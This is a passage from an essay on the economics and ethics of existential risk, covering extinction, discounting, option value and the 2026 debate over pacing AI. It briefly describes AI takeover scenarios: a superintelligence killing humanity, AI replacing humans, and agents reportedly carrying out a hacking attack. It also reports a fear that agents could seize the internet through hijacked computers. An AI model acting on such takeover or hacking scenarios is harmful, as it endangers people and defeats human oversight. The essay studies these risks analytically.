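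Frick argues that humanity itself is worth preserving because of human capacities such as reasoning, acting morally and creating art and science. We can value a species this way without wanting it to have as many members as possible. Ordinary people's reasons seem closer to Frick's than to Bostrom's arithmetic. In Coleman and colleagues' surveys, the most popular reasons for thinking extinction would be bad were the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations and the pain of the people dying.

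These reasons support Parfit's ranking, but they don't make the loss astronomical. A population of ten million could keep music, friendship and science going, so Scheffler and Frick's arguments give little support for filling a supercluster with people. We also can't determine from them how much the present generation should sacrifice for a small reduction in extinction risk.

Torres applies the dispute to artificial superintelligence by separating the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. On what Torres calls an equivalence view, extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths it involves. Further-loss views also count the loss of what would have come afterwards, such as happy lives, art or moral agency. Pro-extinctionists think the world would be better without us, though most condemn using violence to bring about extinction.

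If a superintelligence used sound arguments to convince everyone to stop having children, humanity could peacefully die out over about 120 years. An equivalence theorist would see nothing bad in this, a further-loss theorist would see a tragedy, and most pro-extinctionists would welcome it. If the AI killed everyone with drones or engineered diseases, nearly all of them would call it terrible. Torres mostly holds an equivalence view and doubts that AI will kill us all, but still sees strong reasons to prevent such a catastrophe. The last people might also suffer unusual despair, because they would know that no one would live after them.

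Most of the feared AI scenarios are violent, so the case for preventing them doesn't depend on this dispute. But how much to give up for a small cut in the risk does depend on it, as does whether an AI could be an acceptable successor. Bostrom has defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life". Torres points out that a superintelligence that killed every human might count as humanity on that definition, in which case humanity would not have gone extinct. Two people who both say they want to prevent human extinction could therefore disagree about whether to replace *Homo sapiens*.

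### What if the danger never passes?

Preventing extinction this century secures a long future only if humanity also survives the centuries that follow. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward*, shows how much this matters, using a model that he credits to Toby Ord. Suppose each century that humanity survives has the same value v, and each century brings the same risk of extinction r. To get the value of the third century, for example, humanity must survive three times in a row. The expected value of the future is then

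v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

If r is 20%, the future is worth 4v, or four centuries' worth of value. Removing this century's risk completely would give humanity v for certain, followed by the same prospects as before, worth 4v. The total would rise from 4v to 5v, a gain of only one century's worth of value. If r is 0.1%, the future is worth 999v, and removing this century's risk would raise it to 1,000v, which is again a gain of v.

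This is a serious challenge to the argument from enormous numbers. On Kent's figure, cutting the risk by one in a trillion saves 100,000 lives in expectation. In Thorstad's model, with a 20% risk and ten billion lives per century, the same cut saves about a twentieth of one life. Even if both calculations value each life equally, they differ because Kent's figure is based on humanity lasting a billion years, while a constant 20% risk makes it very unlikely to last even 5,000.

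In this model, prevention is less valuable when the usual risk is higher. If we reduce this century's risk by one percentage point without changing the risk in later centuries, the gain is 0.5v when the usual risk is 2% and 0.05v when it is 20%. Even a policy that cut a 20% risk by a tenth in every century from now on would add only five-ninths of v. Later centuries might be more valuable than ours, but even if the value of a century grew with the square of its number, cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% would add only about 4.5v.

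The result changes if the danger is temporary. If the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one, surviving this century would secure a future worth 1,000v, and removing the 20% risk would add 200v. Thorstad uses the term "time of perils" hypothesis for the idea that risk is high now but will soon fall. The table shows the value, in multiples of v, of cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18%.

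| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk 1% per century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 5 centuries | 0.9 | 8.3 | 82 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 26.9 |
| 20 centuries | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3.0 |

The value of reducing existential risk is high only if the danger ends soon and the later risk is very low. Bostrom's billion-year future requires an even lower risk. For humanity to have just a 1% chance of lasting that long, the risk would have to average less than about one in two million per century. Thorstad (2024), in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that common errors have made leading estimates of this value much too high.

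The astronomer Carl Sagan and Ord both hoped that humanity's wisdom would catch up with its power, which might make the risk fall that far. Thorstad replies that they give few details and that the likely improvements are too small. For instance, if the world's countries acted as one, they would consider everyone's safety and not just their own citizens'. But a country with 5% of the world's population would then be protecting only 20 times as many people as before, and China or India less than seven times as many. He is also unconvinced by the economic argument that richer societies will buy enough safety.

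Settling other planets might help, because one disaster would be less likely to reach everyone. *Space settlement and the time of perils*, a 2024 reply to Thorstad, makes this case. Distance protects well against a pandemic or a nuclear war, but less well against a hostile AI that could travel between settlements, unless some settlements cut themselves off.

AI could itself end the dangerous period if an extremely capable system detected and stopped later threats, perhaps by putting civilisation under one authority. Thorstad mentions this possibility but sets it aside as too complicated for his paper. That is a large omission for anyone who thinks AI is the main danger, because the same technology might make later centuries safe. This is speculative, and a single authority powerful enough to prevent every catastrophe would also be dangerous.

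Even a small chance that the risk will fall can make reducing it now much more valuable. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it drops from 20% to 0.1% after this century and a 90% chance that it stays at 20% forever. Removing this century's risk is then worth 10% of 200v plus 90% of v, or about 21v. So Thorstad's argument greatly weakens the case for reducing existential risk if we are nearly certain that the danger will last, but much less if we are unsure, and few people can justify near-certainty about the next thousand years.

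### Survival and the quality of the future

The value v also depends on how well people live. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, but its future if it survives would be only 10% as good as the best it could achieve. The expected value is then 8% of the best possible. Removing all extinction risk would raise this to 10%, while doubling the quality of the surviving future would raise it to 16%. William MacAskill and colleagues at Forethought, a research organisation, have argued since 2025 that improving the future may matter at least as much as ensuring that humanity survives.

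The conclusion depends on how far a typical future would fall short of the best. If it would be 90% as good and the risk of extinction is 20%, the expected value is 72% of the best possible. Removing the risk of extinction would then add 18 percentage points, while perfecting the future would add only eight. Schubert and colleagues' American participants expected the future to be about as good as the present, and those who expected a better future considered extinction worse than the others did. If most future lives would be miserable, preventing extinction could do harm.

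The test that Thorstad applies to survival also applies to improving the future. A just constitution that lasts for a million years could matter as much as avoiding a catastrophe, but if a later government repeals it after 50 years, most of the benefit goes to people born fairly soon, however long humanity survives.

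## Should the welfare of later generations be discounted?

In Thorstad's model, a century of good life has the same value whenever it comes. But economists assessing a dam or a climate policy usually apply a yearly discount rate, called the social discount rate, to its future benefits. A change of one percentage point in the rate makes little difference over a few years, but over centuries it can determine the result.

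### Discounting money and discounting welfare

One reason to discount is that later people may be richer than we are, so an extra $100 would do less for them than for us. A more controversial reason is that their welfare itself counts for less because it comes later. The pure rate of time preference measures only this second kind of discounting.

The Ramsey rule, named after the philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey, who published the theory of saving behind it in 1928, combines the two. Suppose a planner adds up welfare over time, multiplying welfare t years from now by e^(−δt), where δ is the pure rate. Suppose also that consumption per person grows at a rate g and that the curvature of utility is γ. With a γ of 1, an extra dollar does half as much good for someone twice as rich; with a γ of 2, it does a quarter as much.

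After t years, people consume e^(gt) times as much as today, so an extra dollar does them e^(−γgt) times as much good. The planner also multiplies by e^(−δt) for the delay. A dollar in t years is therefore worth e^(−(δ + γg)t) dollars now, which means that the social discount rate is

r = δ + γg.

The discount rate equals pure time preference plus the curvature of utility (γ) times growth (g). The γg term discounts a future dollar because later people are expected to be richer, not because they live later. If they were going to be poorer than us, g would be negative and this term would make a dollar worth more to them than to us.

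When we count deaths instead of dollars, the γg term drops out and only δ, the pure rate, remains. Suppose a decision today will cause a million deaths in 500 years. At a pure rate of 0.1%, they count as about 607,000 deaths today. At 1% they count as about 6,700, and at 1.5% as about 550.

### Stern and Nordhaus

The best-known dispute over these numbers began in 2006, when a British government review of the economics of climate change, led by the economist Nicholas Stern, called for large and immediate cuts in emissions. The Yale economist William Nordhaus (2006) replied in *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change* that this conclusion depended on a pure rate close to zero.

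*Discounting disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) gives 1.4% as Stern's central discount rate and 4.5% as Nordhaus's long-term rate. The table shows how the Ramsey rule produces these rates. Nordhaus's δ and γ come from his 2008 climate model, and the growth rate beside them is the value needed to bring the total to 4.5%.

| | Pure rate (δ) | Curvature (γ) | Growth (g) | Social discount rate | Value today of $1 million of damage in 100 years |
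|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | $247,000 |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 1.5% | 4.5% | $11,000 |

On these figures, most of the 3.1-percentage-point gap between the two men's discount rates comes from γg, and the pure rate explains only 1.4 points. Nordhaus's higher curvature gives more priority to whoever is poorer, and he expects that to be us. So the dispute is only partly about whether future generations matter as much as we do, though people often describe it that way.

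Nordhaus tested Stern's pure rate with a hypothetical climate flaw that would destroy 0.01% of world output every year from 2200 onwards. With a γ of 1, losing a given share of income reduces welfare by the same amount however rich people are, so only the pure rate, δ, matters. At Stern's 0.1%, the years after 2200 together count as much as about 820 present years, so preventing the flaw would be worth about 8% of one year's world consumption today. (Nordhaus's draft says 15%, and he changed the example's numbers before publication.) At 1.5%, the same years count as fewer than four, and prevention would be worth less than 0.04% of a year's consumption.

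Nordhaus found the result of near-zero discounting absurd, but it's less absurd given that the loss would never end. Still, almost half of those 820 years' worth of value lies more than a thousand years away, and nobody can say much about the world economy that far ahead.

### The case against pure time preference

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick argued that, from an impartial point of view, the date at which people live can't affect the value of their happiness. Ramsey also thought it ethically indefensible to discount later enjoyments merely because they are later, and he blamed the practice on a weak imagination. He thought δ should be zero in the formula that carries his name.

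In 1992 Parfit and the economist Tyler Cowen asked readers to imagine learning, just after turning 21, that they would soon die of cancer because Cleopatra had once wanted more dessert. No one would think the 2,000-year gap made this acceptable. Yet at a pure discount rate of 1% a year, one death in Cleopatra's time would outweigh about 800 million deaths today.

Parfit and Cowen also thought that people who defend discounting usually have something else in mind, such as uncertainty or economic growth. They wanted us to account for these directly, because such factors don't change at a steady yearly rate. For example, the chance of a leak from a slowly corroding nuclear waste container rises over the centuries, but a planner who discounted later leaks as "less certain" would treat it as falling.

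I find no good answer to this argument if the only thing that separates two people is when they live.

 The better arguments for a positive rate therefore appeal to something besides the date.

### Reasons to favour nearer generations

Most people think parents may do more for their own children than for strangers, and a generation might likewise owe more to its children than to people born in a thousand years. Mogensen defends this idea in *The only ethical argument for positive delta*. He notes that moral philosophers broadly agree on a pure discount rate of zero, and suggests that they have neglected reasons that depend on our relationship to the people affected.

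Parfit had raised two objections to this approach. First, special ties may justify buying your daughter a present instead of helping a stranger, but not poisoning the stranger's well for her benefit. Second, our concern for remote descendants should not keep shrinking towards nothing. One philosopher surveyed in *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons* (Nesje, Drupp and colleagues, 2023) borrowed the Confucian idea of "differentiated love" to favour a positive rate that falls to zero over a few generations, which avoids the second problem.

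Suppose the pure rate is 1% for the first century and zero afterwards. A million deaths 500 years from now would then count as about 368,000, compared with 6,700 if the 1% rate continued throughout. So partiality can justify some discounting, but it gives little support to compounding the discount indefinitely, which makes distant catastrophes count for almost nothing.

Another argument against a rate near zero is that it would demand extreme saving. Suppose capital earns 4% a year however much people save, and nothing else raises incomes. Under the Ramsey rule, consumption in the best plan grows at the rate g that satisfies 4% = δ + γg. With Stern's δ of 0.1% and γ of 1, g is 3.9% a year. Capital that earns 4% can grow by 3.9% only if people reinvest 97.5% of their income, which leaves them 2.5% to live on.

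Raising γ to 2 while keeping the pure rate δ at 0.1% cuts saving from 97.5% of income to about 49%, whereas raising δ to 1.5% cuts it only to 62.5%. People can also accept that a sacrifice would do the most good but deny that they must make it, as they can with longtermism. Greaves draws the same distinction in *Discounting for climate change*. They can then refuse to save 97.5% of their income without claiming that later people's welfare is worth less.

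The third argument appeals to people's actual preferences. Nordhaus wants the parameters to fit the returns that savers and investors get. If capital earns 4.5% and consumption grows by 1.5%, a γ of 1 implies a pure rate of 3%, a γ of 2 implies 1.5%, and a γ of 3 implies zero. Market returns alone therefore can't show that people discount future welfare, since a strong enough preference for helping the poorer generation would explain the same returns.

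Markets also leave out people who haven't been born. A saver who prefers a holiday now to a better pension is trading off parts of her own life, and we can learn little from that about what she may impose on someone else. Democratic governments have some reason to follow their citizens' wishes, but that reason concerns who should decide and doesn't make later welfare less valuable.

### What experts recommend

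Drupp and colleagues wrote to 627 researchers who had published on discounting in leading economics journals, with questions about public projects whose effects are more than 100 years away. By November 2014, 197 had responded, 185 of them with numerical answers.

| | Median | Mean | Most common answer | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure rate of time preference | 0.5% | 1.1% | 0% | 0% to 8% |
| Curvature of utility | 1 | 1.35 | 1 | 0 to 5 |
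| Growth in consumption per person | 1.6% | 1.7% | 2% | −2% to 5% |
| Social discount rate | 2% | 2.27% | 2% | 0% to 10% |

The experts came fairly close to agreement on the social discount rate, with more than three-quarters finding 2% acceptable. They disagreed much more about the pure rate. About 38% chose a value between zero and 0.1%, and the median was 0.5%. At that median rate, a million deaths in 500 years would count the same as about 82,000 deaths today.

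Most of the experts didn't follow the simple Ramsey rule either. When Drupp and colleagues put each expert's own parameters into the rule, the average discount rate was 3.48%, about 1.2 percentage points higher than the average rate the experts recommended. Experts who mentioned uncertainty or the growing scarcity of environmental goods in their comments tended to recommend lower rates.

Nesje and colleagues gave the same survey to philosophers in 2016 and 2017. They identified 46 with relevant expertise, of whom 29 took part and only 15 gave numbers. The philosophers' average social discount rate was also 2.27%. Their median pure rate was just 0.075% and their median curvature was 1.25, but these two differences from the earlier respondents roughly cancelled out.

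The differences between the two groups cancel out only for money. The wealth effect does not apply to deaths, so a million deaths in 500 years count as about 687,000 today at the philosophers' median pure rate and 82,000 at the economists'. The groups' agreement on a 2% rate for climate policy is therefore weak evidence of how either would weigh distant deaths. The philosophers' median is also only a rough guide, because so few of them answered.

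*The Discounting Premium Puzzle* (Gollier, van der Ploeg and Zheng, 2022), a newer survey of economists, found an average discount rate of 2.28% for climate damage, with a standard deviation of 2.22 percentage points. Three-quarters of respondents wanted the rate to depend on a project's risks. Extra intensive care beds, for instance, are most useful in a pandemic, when the economy is weak, so their benefits should be discounted at a lower rate than those of a railway that is busiest in a boom. The same reasoning favours a lower rate for protection against catastrophes that leave survivors poor.

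### Why uncertainty lowers the rate over time

The economist Martin Weitzman showed that we shouldn't simply average the rates we think might be right. Suppose there is an even chance that the correct rate is 1% or 5%. The average is 3%, but what a planner needs is the average of the values that the two rates produce. In symbols, if ρ is the unknown rate and E means the average over its possible values, the effective rate for a benefit t years away is

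r(t) = −(1/t) × ln E[e^(−ρt)].

| Years until a benefit of $1 million | Effective rate | Value today | Value today at a fixed 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.8% | $756,000 | $741,000 |
| 100 | 1.7% | $187,000 | $50,000 |
| 500 | 1.1% | $3,400 | 31 cents |

After 500 years, the 5% rate reduces the benefit to almost nothing, so nearly all the remaining value comes from the possibility that 1% is right. The effective rate keeps falling towards the lowest rate we consider possible.

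Weitzman applied this to the answers of 2,160 economists, who recommended discount rates from −3% to 27%. *The Weitzman premium on the social cost of carbon* (2025) instead uses the preferences of almost 80,000 people in 76 countries, partly because economists' attitudes aren't typical. It calls the very long run a "dictatorship of the patient", because impatient people's views carry almost no weight by then. In *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change* (2007), Weitzman was sceptical of imposing a very low rate but stressed how unsure economists are about which rate to use.

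Weitzman assumed that a single unknown growth rate, and so a single discount rate, would last forever. If growth instead varied independently from year to year, good and bad years would tend to offset each other and the discount rate would stay constant. As Gollier and colleagues explain, the discount rate for safe benefits falls over time only if shocks to growth persist.

Some people use the same formula for moral uncertainty. If you think pure rates of 0.1% and 1.5% are equally likely to be correct, a million deaths in 500 years count as about 304,000 deaths today, which implies an effective rate of only 0.24%. This is a reasonable compromise, but it assumes we can average moral views like forecasts. Someone who is sure that nearer generations matter more has no reason to accept it.

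### When a technology changes the discount rate

Among experts who favoured a positive pure rate, Nesje and colleagues found that the most common reason was the danger that humanity won't survive. Stern gave the same reason for his rate of 0.1%. If the yearly chance of extinction is h, the chance that humanity still exists after t years is e^(−ht). This has the same form as the discount factor for pure time preference, so economists can add h to δ. An h of 0.1% a year implies almost a 10% chance of extinction per century.

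If Stern's 0.1% stands only for the risk of extinction, it doesn't give anyone's life less weight. The 607,000 deaths in the earlier example are a million deaths multiplied by a 61% chance that people will still exist. *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk* defends positive rates on similar grounds, as a way of discounting for probability, and answers objections from Parfit and Broome.

One philosopher in Nesje and colleagues' survey called this "shoehorning existential risk into the discount rate" but thought it reasonable for something as complicated as climate policy. This approach works when the policy hardly affects the risk. Stern's team made this assumption explicit by treating the possibility of extinction as exogenous, meaning unaffected by the decision under study.

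This assumption fails for a technology that might end humanity or protect it. If welfare is constant at w a year and the only reason to discount is a yearly extinction risk h, the expected value of the future is w/h. The table compares three options, measured in years of welfare at today's level. A careless planner keeps the discount rate at 0.1% for every option, while a careful one sets it to the extinction risk under each option.

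| Option | Welfare per year | Yearly extinction risk | Value with the rate fixed at 0.1% | Value with the option's own risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new technology | 1 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Technology that makes life better but riskier | 1.5 | 0.2% | 1,500 | 750 |
| Technology with a 10% risk at launch that then makes life safer | 1 | 0.01% after launch | 900 | 9,000 |

The careless planner wrongly accepts the technology that makes life riskier and wrongly rejects the one that makes it safer. The mistake matters less to someone who does discount later welfare. With a pure discount rate of 1.5% on top of the extinction risk, the three options are worth about 63, 88 and 60 years, so the riskier technology is the best option even when the planner calculates correctly.

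It's also easy to count the same danger twice. Jones's and Bostrom's models already have separate terms for the chance that AI kills everyone, so the discount rate used in them has to exclude that chance.

The risk of extinction raises the discount rate because no one would be left to use a future benefit, but the risk of a disaster that people survive lowers it. Suppose γ is 2, consumption normally grows by 2% a year and the pure rate is zero, which gives a discount rate of 4%. If there is also a 1% chance each year of a disaster that halves consumption, the rate for safe benefits falls to about 0.9%, according to a formula that Drupp and colleagues take from earlier work on economic disasters. The rate falls because an extra dollar would be so valuable to the impoverished survivors.

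Transformative technology also changes g. If growth rose from 1.3% to 10%, Stern's parameters would give a discount rate of 10.1% instead of 1.4%. But the Ramsey rule is meant for small changes to an economy whose path is already set. The standard framework also takes population size as given, as Greaves points out, so it provides no way to compare a world with people in it to an empty one. A planner deciding whether to risk extinction has to compare whole futures, including how many people live in each, and the discount rate can't determine how much those people's existence is worth.

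## When does irreversible harm justify waiting?

Delaying a dangerous technology has option value if the harm might be permanent and people will know more about the technology later. A simple example shows how large that value can be.

### The value of keeping a choice open

Suppose a technology is benign with probability 0.8 and harmful with probability 0.2. If it is benign, it yields 100 in each of two periods. If it is harmful, adopting it in either period causes a permanent loss of 600.

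| Choice | Result if benign | Result if harmful | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt now | 200 | −600 | 40 |
| Never adopt | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait one period, learn the truth, then decide | 100 | 0 | 80 |
| Wait one period, learn nothing, then adopt | 100 | −600 | −40 |

Waiting to learn whether the technology is harmful is worth 80, while adopting it now is worth 40. Compared with adopting now, waiting gives up 100 if the technology is benign but avoids a loss of 600 if it is harmful. A planner who considers only the first two choices will still adopt now, because 40 is more than zero.

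Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, introduced this reasoning for decisions about developing natural land, and the economist Claude Henry published a similar argument the same year. The reasoning holds even if the planner doesn't dislike risk. Arrow and Fisher used the term quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. In this example, the quasi-option value is 80, because a planner who waited and learned nothing would do best never to adopt, which is worth zero.

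The case for waiting depends on the harm being permanent and on people learning enough from the delay. If people could shut down a harmful technology after one period and limit the loss to 300, adopting now would be worth 100, more than waiting would be. Waiting one period for a safety test would be better than adopting now only if the test caught more than two-thirds of harmful technologies.

### When only use reveals the danger

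Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives with time, whether or not the project goes ahead. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls this "independent learning". If people can learn the truth only by using the technology, a planner who waits will face the same odds and have one less period to benefit. Waiting is then worth nothing, and adopting now, at 40, is the best of the four choices.

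A small trial may be better still. If a tenth of the economy adopts the technology in the first period and the trial reveals the truth, the expected value is 76, almost as much as learning the truth for free. This assumes that the trial would do only a tenth of the damage of full adoption. If it could cause the full loss of 600, its expected value would be −32.

A trial works well for a new teaching tool, which can harm only the pupils who use it, but badly for an engineered virus that might escape. AI could be like either, depending on the system and how well its developers can contain it. Researchers can learn a lot about an AI model before releasing it, but they have to build it first, and building it may already carry some of the risk.

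### A model of gradual adoption

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) extend the argument to a whole economy. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. In their numerical example, the new technology has a 20% chance of eventually causing a disaster, which would come after 20 years on average. Half the sectors using the technology would then be unable to switch back, and each year they would suffer damage of one to five times what the technology produces.

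Each year without a disaster makes one less likely to be coming. A sector should switch once this year's gain is greater than the expected cost of getting stuck:

N − O > b × λ × η × [O/(r − g_O) + (D − 1) × N/(r − g_N)].

N and O are output with the new and old technologies, and g_N and g_O are their growth rates. The current belief that a disaster is coming is b, λ is the yearly chance that it arrives if it is coming, and η is the chance of getting stuck. D is the yearly damage as a multiple of N, and r is the discount rate. The term in square brackets is the present value of everything a stuck sector would lose.

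The table applies this condition to Acemoglu and Lensman's numbers, with a discount rate of 4% and the old technology growing at 2% a year. The two technologies start out equally good.

| Years without a disaster | Belief that one is coming | Share of sectors that should have switched if the new technology grows at 2.6% | Share if it grows at 3.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
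| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

Adoption starts slowly and then speeds up. A faster-growing technology takes longer to spread through the whole economy because damage grows with the technology's power. At a 4% discount rate, damage that starts at $1 a year has a present value of $71 if it grows by 2.6% a year, but $500 if it grows by 3.8%. When a disaster would do damage worth less than the value of what the technology produces, faster growth instead favours wider adoption.

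The size of this effect depends heavily on the growth rate being so close to the discount rate. The model requires growth to stay below the discount rate, so it can't represent the explosive growth that some people expect from AI. It also leaves out extinction, because society always survives the disaster. So the 40- and 60-year schedules are best read as illustrations of how the model works.

Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that society learns about a technology's risks at the same rate however much the technology is used. They argue that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread, but accept that early use might teach society more. If most learning comes from use, and people can reverse their mistakes, a faster rollout could be the more cautious choice.

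Acemoglu and Lensman's case for regulation doesn't depend on those schedules. Firms that bear only part of the damage will switch to the new technology too early. A social media platform, for example, might profit from AI-generated disinformation that harms democracy. A tax on using the technology could slow firms down, but a single rate for every sector can't change the order in which they switch, and the most dangerous uses may be the most profitable. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore suggest keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until there is enough evidence that it is safe.

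### Extreme risks with poorly known odds

These calculations assume that the planner knows the odds. In 2009 Weitzman argued that this assumption can hide most of the danger. He was writing about climate change, where people have little data about the worst outcomes.

Suppose that each time a possible loss gets ten times larger, it becomes 100 times less likely. The largest losses then add little to the expected harm. If it instead becomes only five times less likely, each tenfold increase in the loss adds twice as much expected harm as the one before, and the total has no limit. With little data, nobody can rule out the second pattern, so the result of a cost-benefit analysis can depend almost entirely on how bad the analyst thinks the worst case could be.

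For AI, the worst case is usually extinction, and people who hold the impersonal view disagree with those who hold the person-affecting view about how bad that would be. Weitzman's argument is a good reason to distrust an analysis that leaves out extreme outcomes. It doesn't establish that waiting is safer, because going without a technology can also carry dangers whose odds are poorly known. Without advanced AI, for instance, people might be unable to stop an engineered pandemic.

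The precautionary principle is a less mathematical response to the same uncertainty. Oman Observer's *The right way to regulate AI* describes it as slowing down and learning more when an activity could cause irreparable harm. The article applies the principle to a March 2023 open letter. In the letter, more than 1,000 researchers and executives, including Acemoglu, asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but no visible pause followed.

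In this form, the principle is close to option value, since the purpose of slowing down is to learn. But it doesn't specify how likely the harm must be or how much benefit we should give up to avoid it. A stricter version, which forbids any activity that might do irreparable harm, would have stopped the particle colliders.

Delay can also cause irreversible losses, for example when people die waiting for a cure. The OECD notes that the costs of a policy can be permanent too, as when firms buy equipment that has only one use. In the two-period example, a planner who waits never recovers the first period's benefits. If those benefits were 200 instead of 100, adopting now would be worth 120, while waiting would still be worth 80.

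### How long should we wait?

A model that Binder published in 2021, which Bostrom summarises, gives a simple rule. Let h be the background hazard, the yearly chance of a catastrophe while the technology is delayed. The chance that civilisation lasts until year t is then e^(−ht). If a launch in year t would succeed with probability s(t), the overall chance of a good outcome is

V(t) = e^(−ht) × s(t).

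Taking the derivative and dividing by V gives

V′/V = s′/s − h.

Waiting improves the odds as long as s′/s, the yearly proportional gain in the chance of success, is greater than the background hazard. The best time to launch is when the two are equal.

For a simplified calculation, suppose that the launch risk p starts at 20% and halves every five years. It then falls at a continuous rate k of ln 2/5, or about 13.9% a year. Since s is 1 − p, the rule becomes kp/(1 − p) = h, which gives a launch risk of

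p = h/(h + k).

The table shows how the best length of wait depends on the danger the decision-maker is worried about. Every row of the last column assumes a 0.1% yearly chance that civilisation collapses before the launch.

| Danger during the wait | Yearly chance | Best wait | Launch risk at that point | Chance that civilisation survives the wait and the launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse of civilisation | 0.1% | 24 years | 0.7% | 97% |
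| Destruction of one country in a war | 1% | 8 years | 7% | 93% |
| Death of an average individual | 2.5% | 2 years | 15% | 85% |

These decision-makers could agree on every fact about the technology and still want to launch it at very different times. An average person alive today, with a 2.5% yearly chance of death, would live 40 more years on average. If everyone waited 24 years for civilisation's sake, that person would have about a 45% chance of dying before the launch. If civilisation launched after two years to suit that person, its chance of failing would rise from 3% to 15%. Anyone whose yearly chance of death is above about 3.5% would want to launch immediately.

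In the middle row, a government that fears destruction might accept a launch risk of 7%, even though the rest of the world would prefer to wait until the risk fell below 1%. If the risk is now 10% and researchers publish a safety technique that cuts it to 6%, the government might launch at once when it would otherwise have waited. Publishing the technique could therefore increase the total danger.

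The result also depends on how quickly the risk falls. If it halved every 20 years instead of every five, the best wait for civilisation would be about 57 years, and the average individual would want to launch now. If the risk didn't fall at all, the rule would favour launching immediately, even at a 99% risk, because the model gives no value to the time before the launch. Yet a civilisation with a 0.1% yearly chance of collapse can expect to last another 1,000 years, and most people would place some value on those years. The rule is therefore more useful for choosing when to launch a technology than for deciding whether to launch it.

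### Can faster growth lower the total risk?

If dangerous technologies already exist, staying at the current level of technology isn't safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that speeding up technology in general can therefore make us safer overall, even if it makes the next few years more dangerous.

One reason not to wait is that faster progress can reduce the total risk by shortening the time spent at each level of technology. For example, a dangerous level that lasts 100 years, with a 0.5% chance of catastrophe each year, carries a total risk of about 39%. If civilisation passes through it in 50 years, the risk is about 22%. But if moving twice as fast also doubles the yearly danger, the total is still about 39%. Faster progress therefore reduces the total risk only if the danger comes mainly from living with a technology and not from developing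 it.

The other reason is that richer people are willing to give up more for safety, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have a more valuable future to lose. The danger may therefore rise at first and then fall as society spends more on protection, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. Faster growth makes the safer period come sooner.

The argument depends on demanding conditions. Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider acceleration that is equal across all sectors, and the Kuznets curve requires governments to choose good safety policies as people get richer. In the original 2020 version, Aschenbrenner warned that catastrophe might be unavoidable if the danger grows quickly with the size of the economy while the returns to research fall rapidly. A commenter on the forum post *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* objected that countries build dangerous weapons because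 they fear their rivals, and might keep doing so however rich they became.

In the latest version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may be high. This is a good argument against stopping technological progress in general, but a much weaker one against slowing one dangerous technology while safety research continues, since that would change the balance between sectors as well as the overall speed.

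### The 2026 dispute over slowing AI

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that society may need "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). According to Fortune (2026), they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing AI that automates AI research. They didn't ask for a pause (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*). This is a direct appeal to option value, since they wanted the ability to slow down before anyone decided whether to use it.

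Fist and Khan reach a similar conclusion in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, written for the Institute for Progress, a think tank. They consider slowing down a serious step because faster AI progress could bring new medicines and other large benefits. They want the government to prepare now with measures that would have few downsides if the fears proved exaggerated.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) and called on companies to start slowing the growth of AI's abilities. He was worried that AI was speeding up its own development. The hacking attack that OpenAI's agents had carried out that summer also worried him, and he feared that within six to twelve months, similar but more capable agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

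Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He now calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. On this view, researchers need a capable model and time to study it before anyone builds a much more powerful one. For similar reasons, Bostrom advises moving quickly towards advanced AI and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

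Binder's rule gives a rough test of Amodei's claim. Assuming a launch risk of 10% and a background hazard of 0.1%, a one-year delay is worthwhile for civilisation if it brings the launch risk below about 9.9%. For the average person alive today, the risk would have to fall below about 7.7%. Amodei gives no figures for how fast safety research would reduce the risk, but the benefit he expects would probably meet the threshold for civilisation easily and might meet the one for people alive today.

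This test assumes that everyone waits. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing view among AI developers that a slowdown may soon be necessary but that no laboratory can risk slowing down alone. If one company waits while a rival launches a harmful system, the first company's caution does not prevent the harm. Dario Amodei of Anthropic therefore proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, then coordinating among companies in democracies, and finally coordinating with other governments. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the general direction.

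The actual pauses have been short. OpenAI stopped training GPT-6 Astra for just over two weeks before releasing it. The US government had also imposed delays. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of a model.

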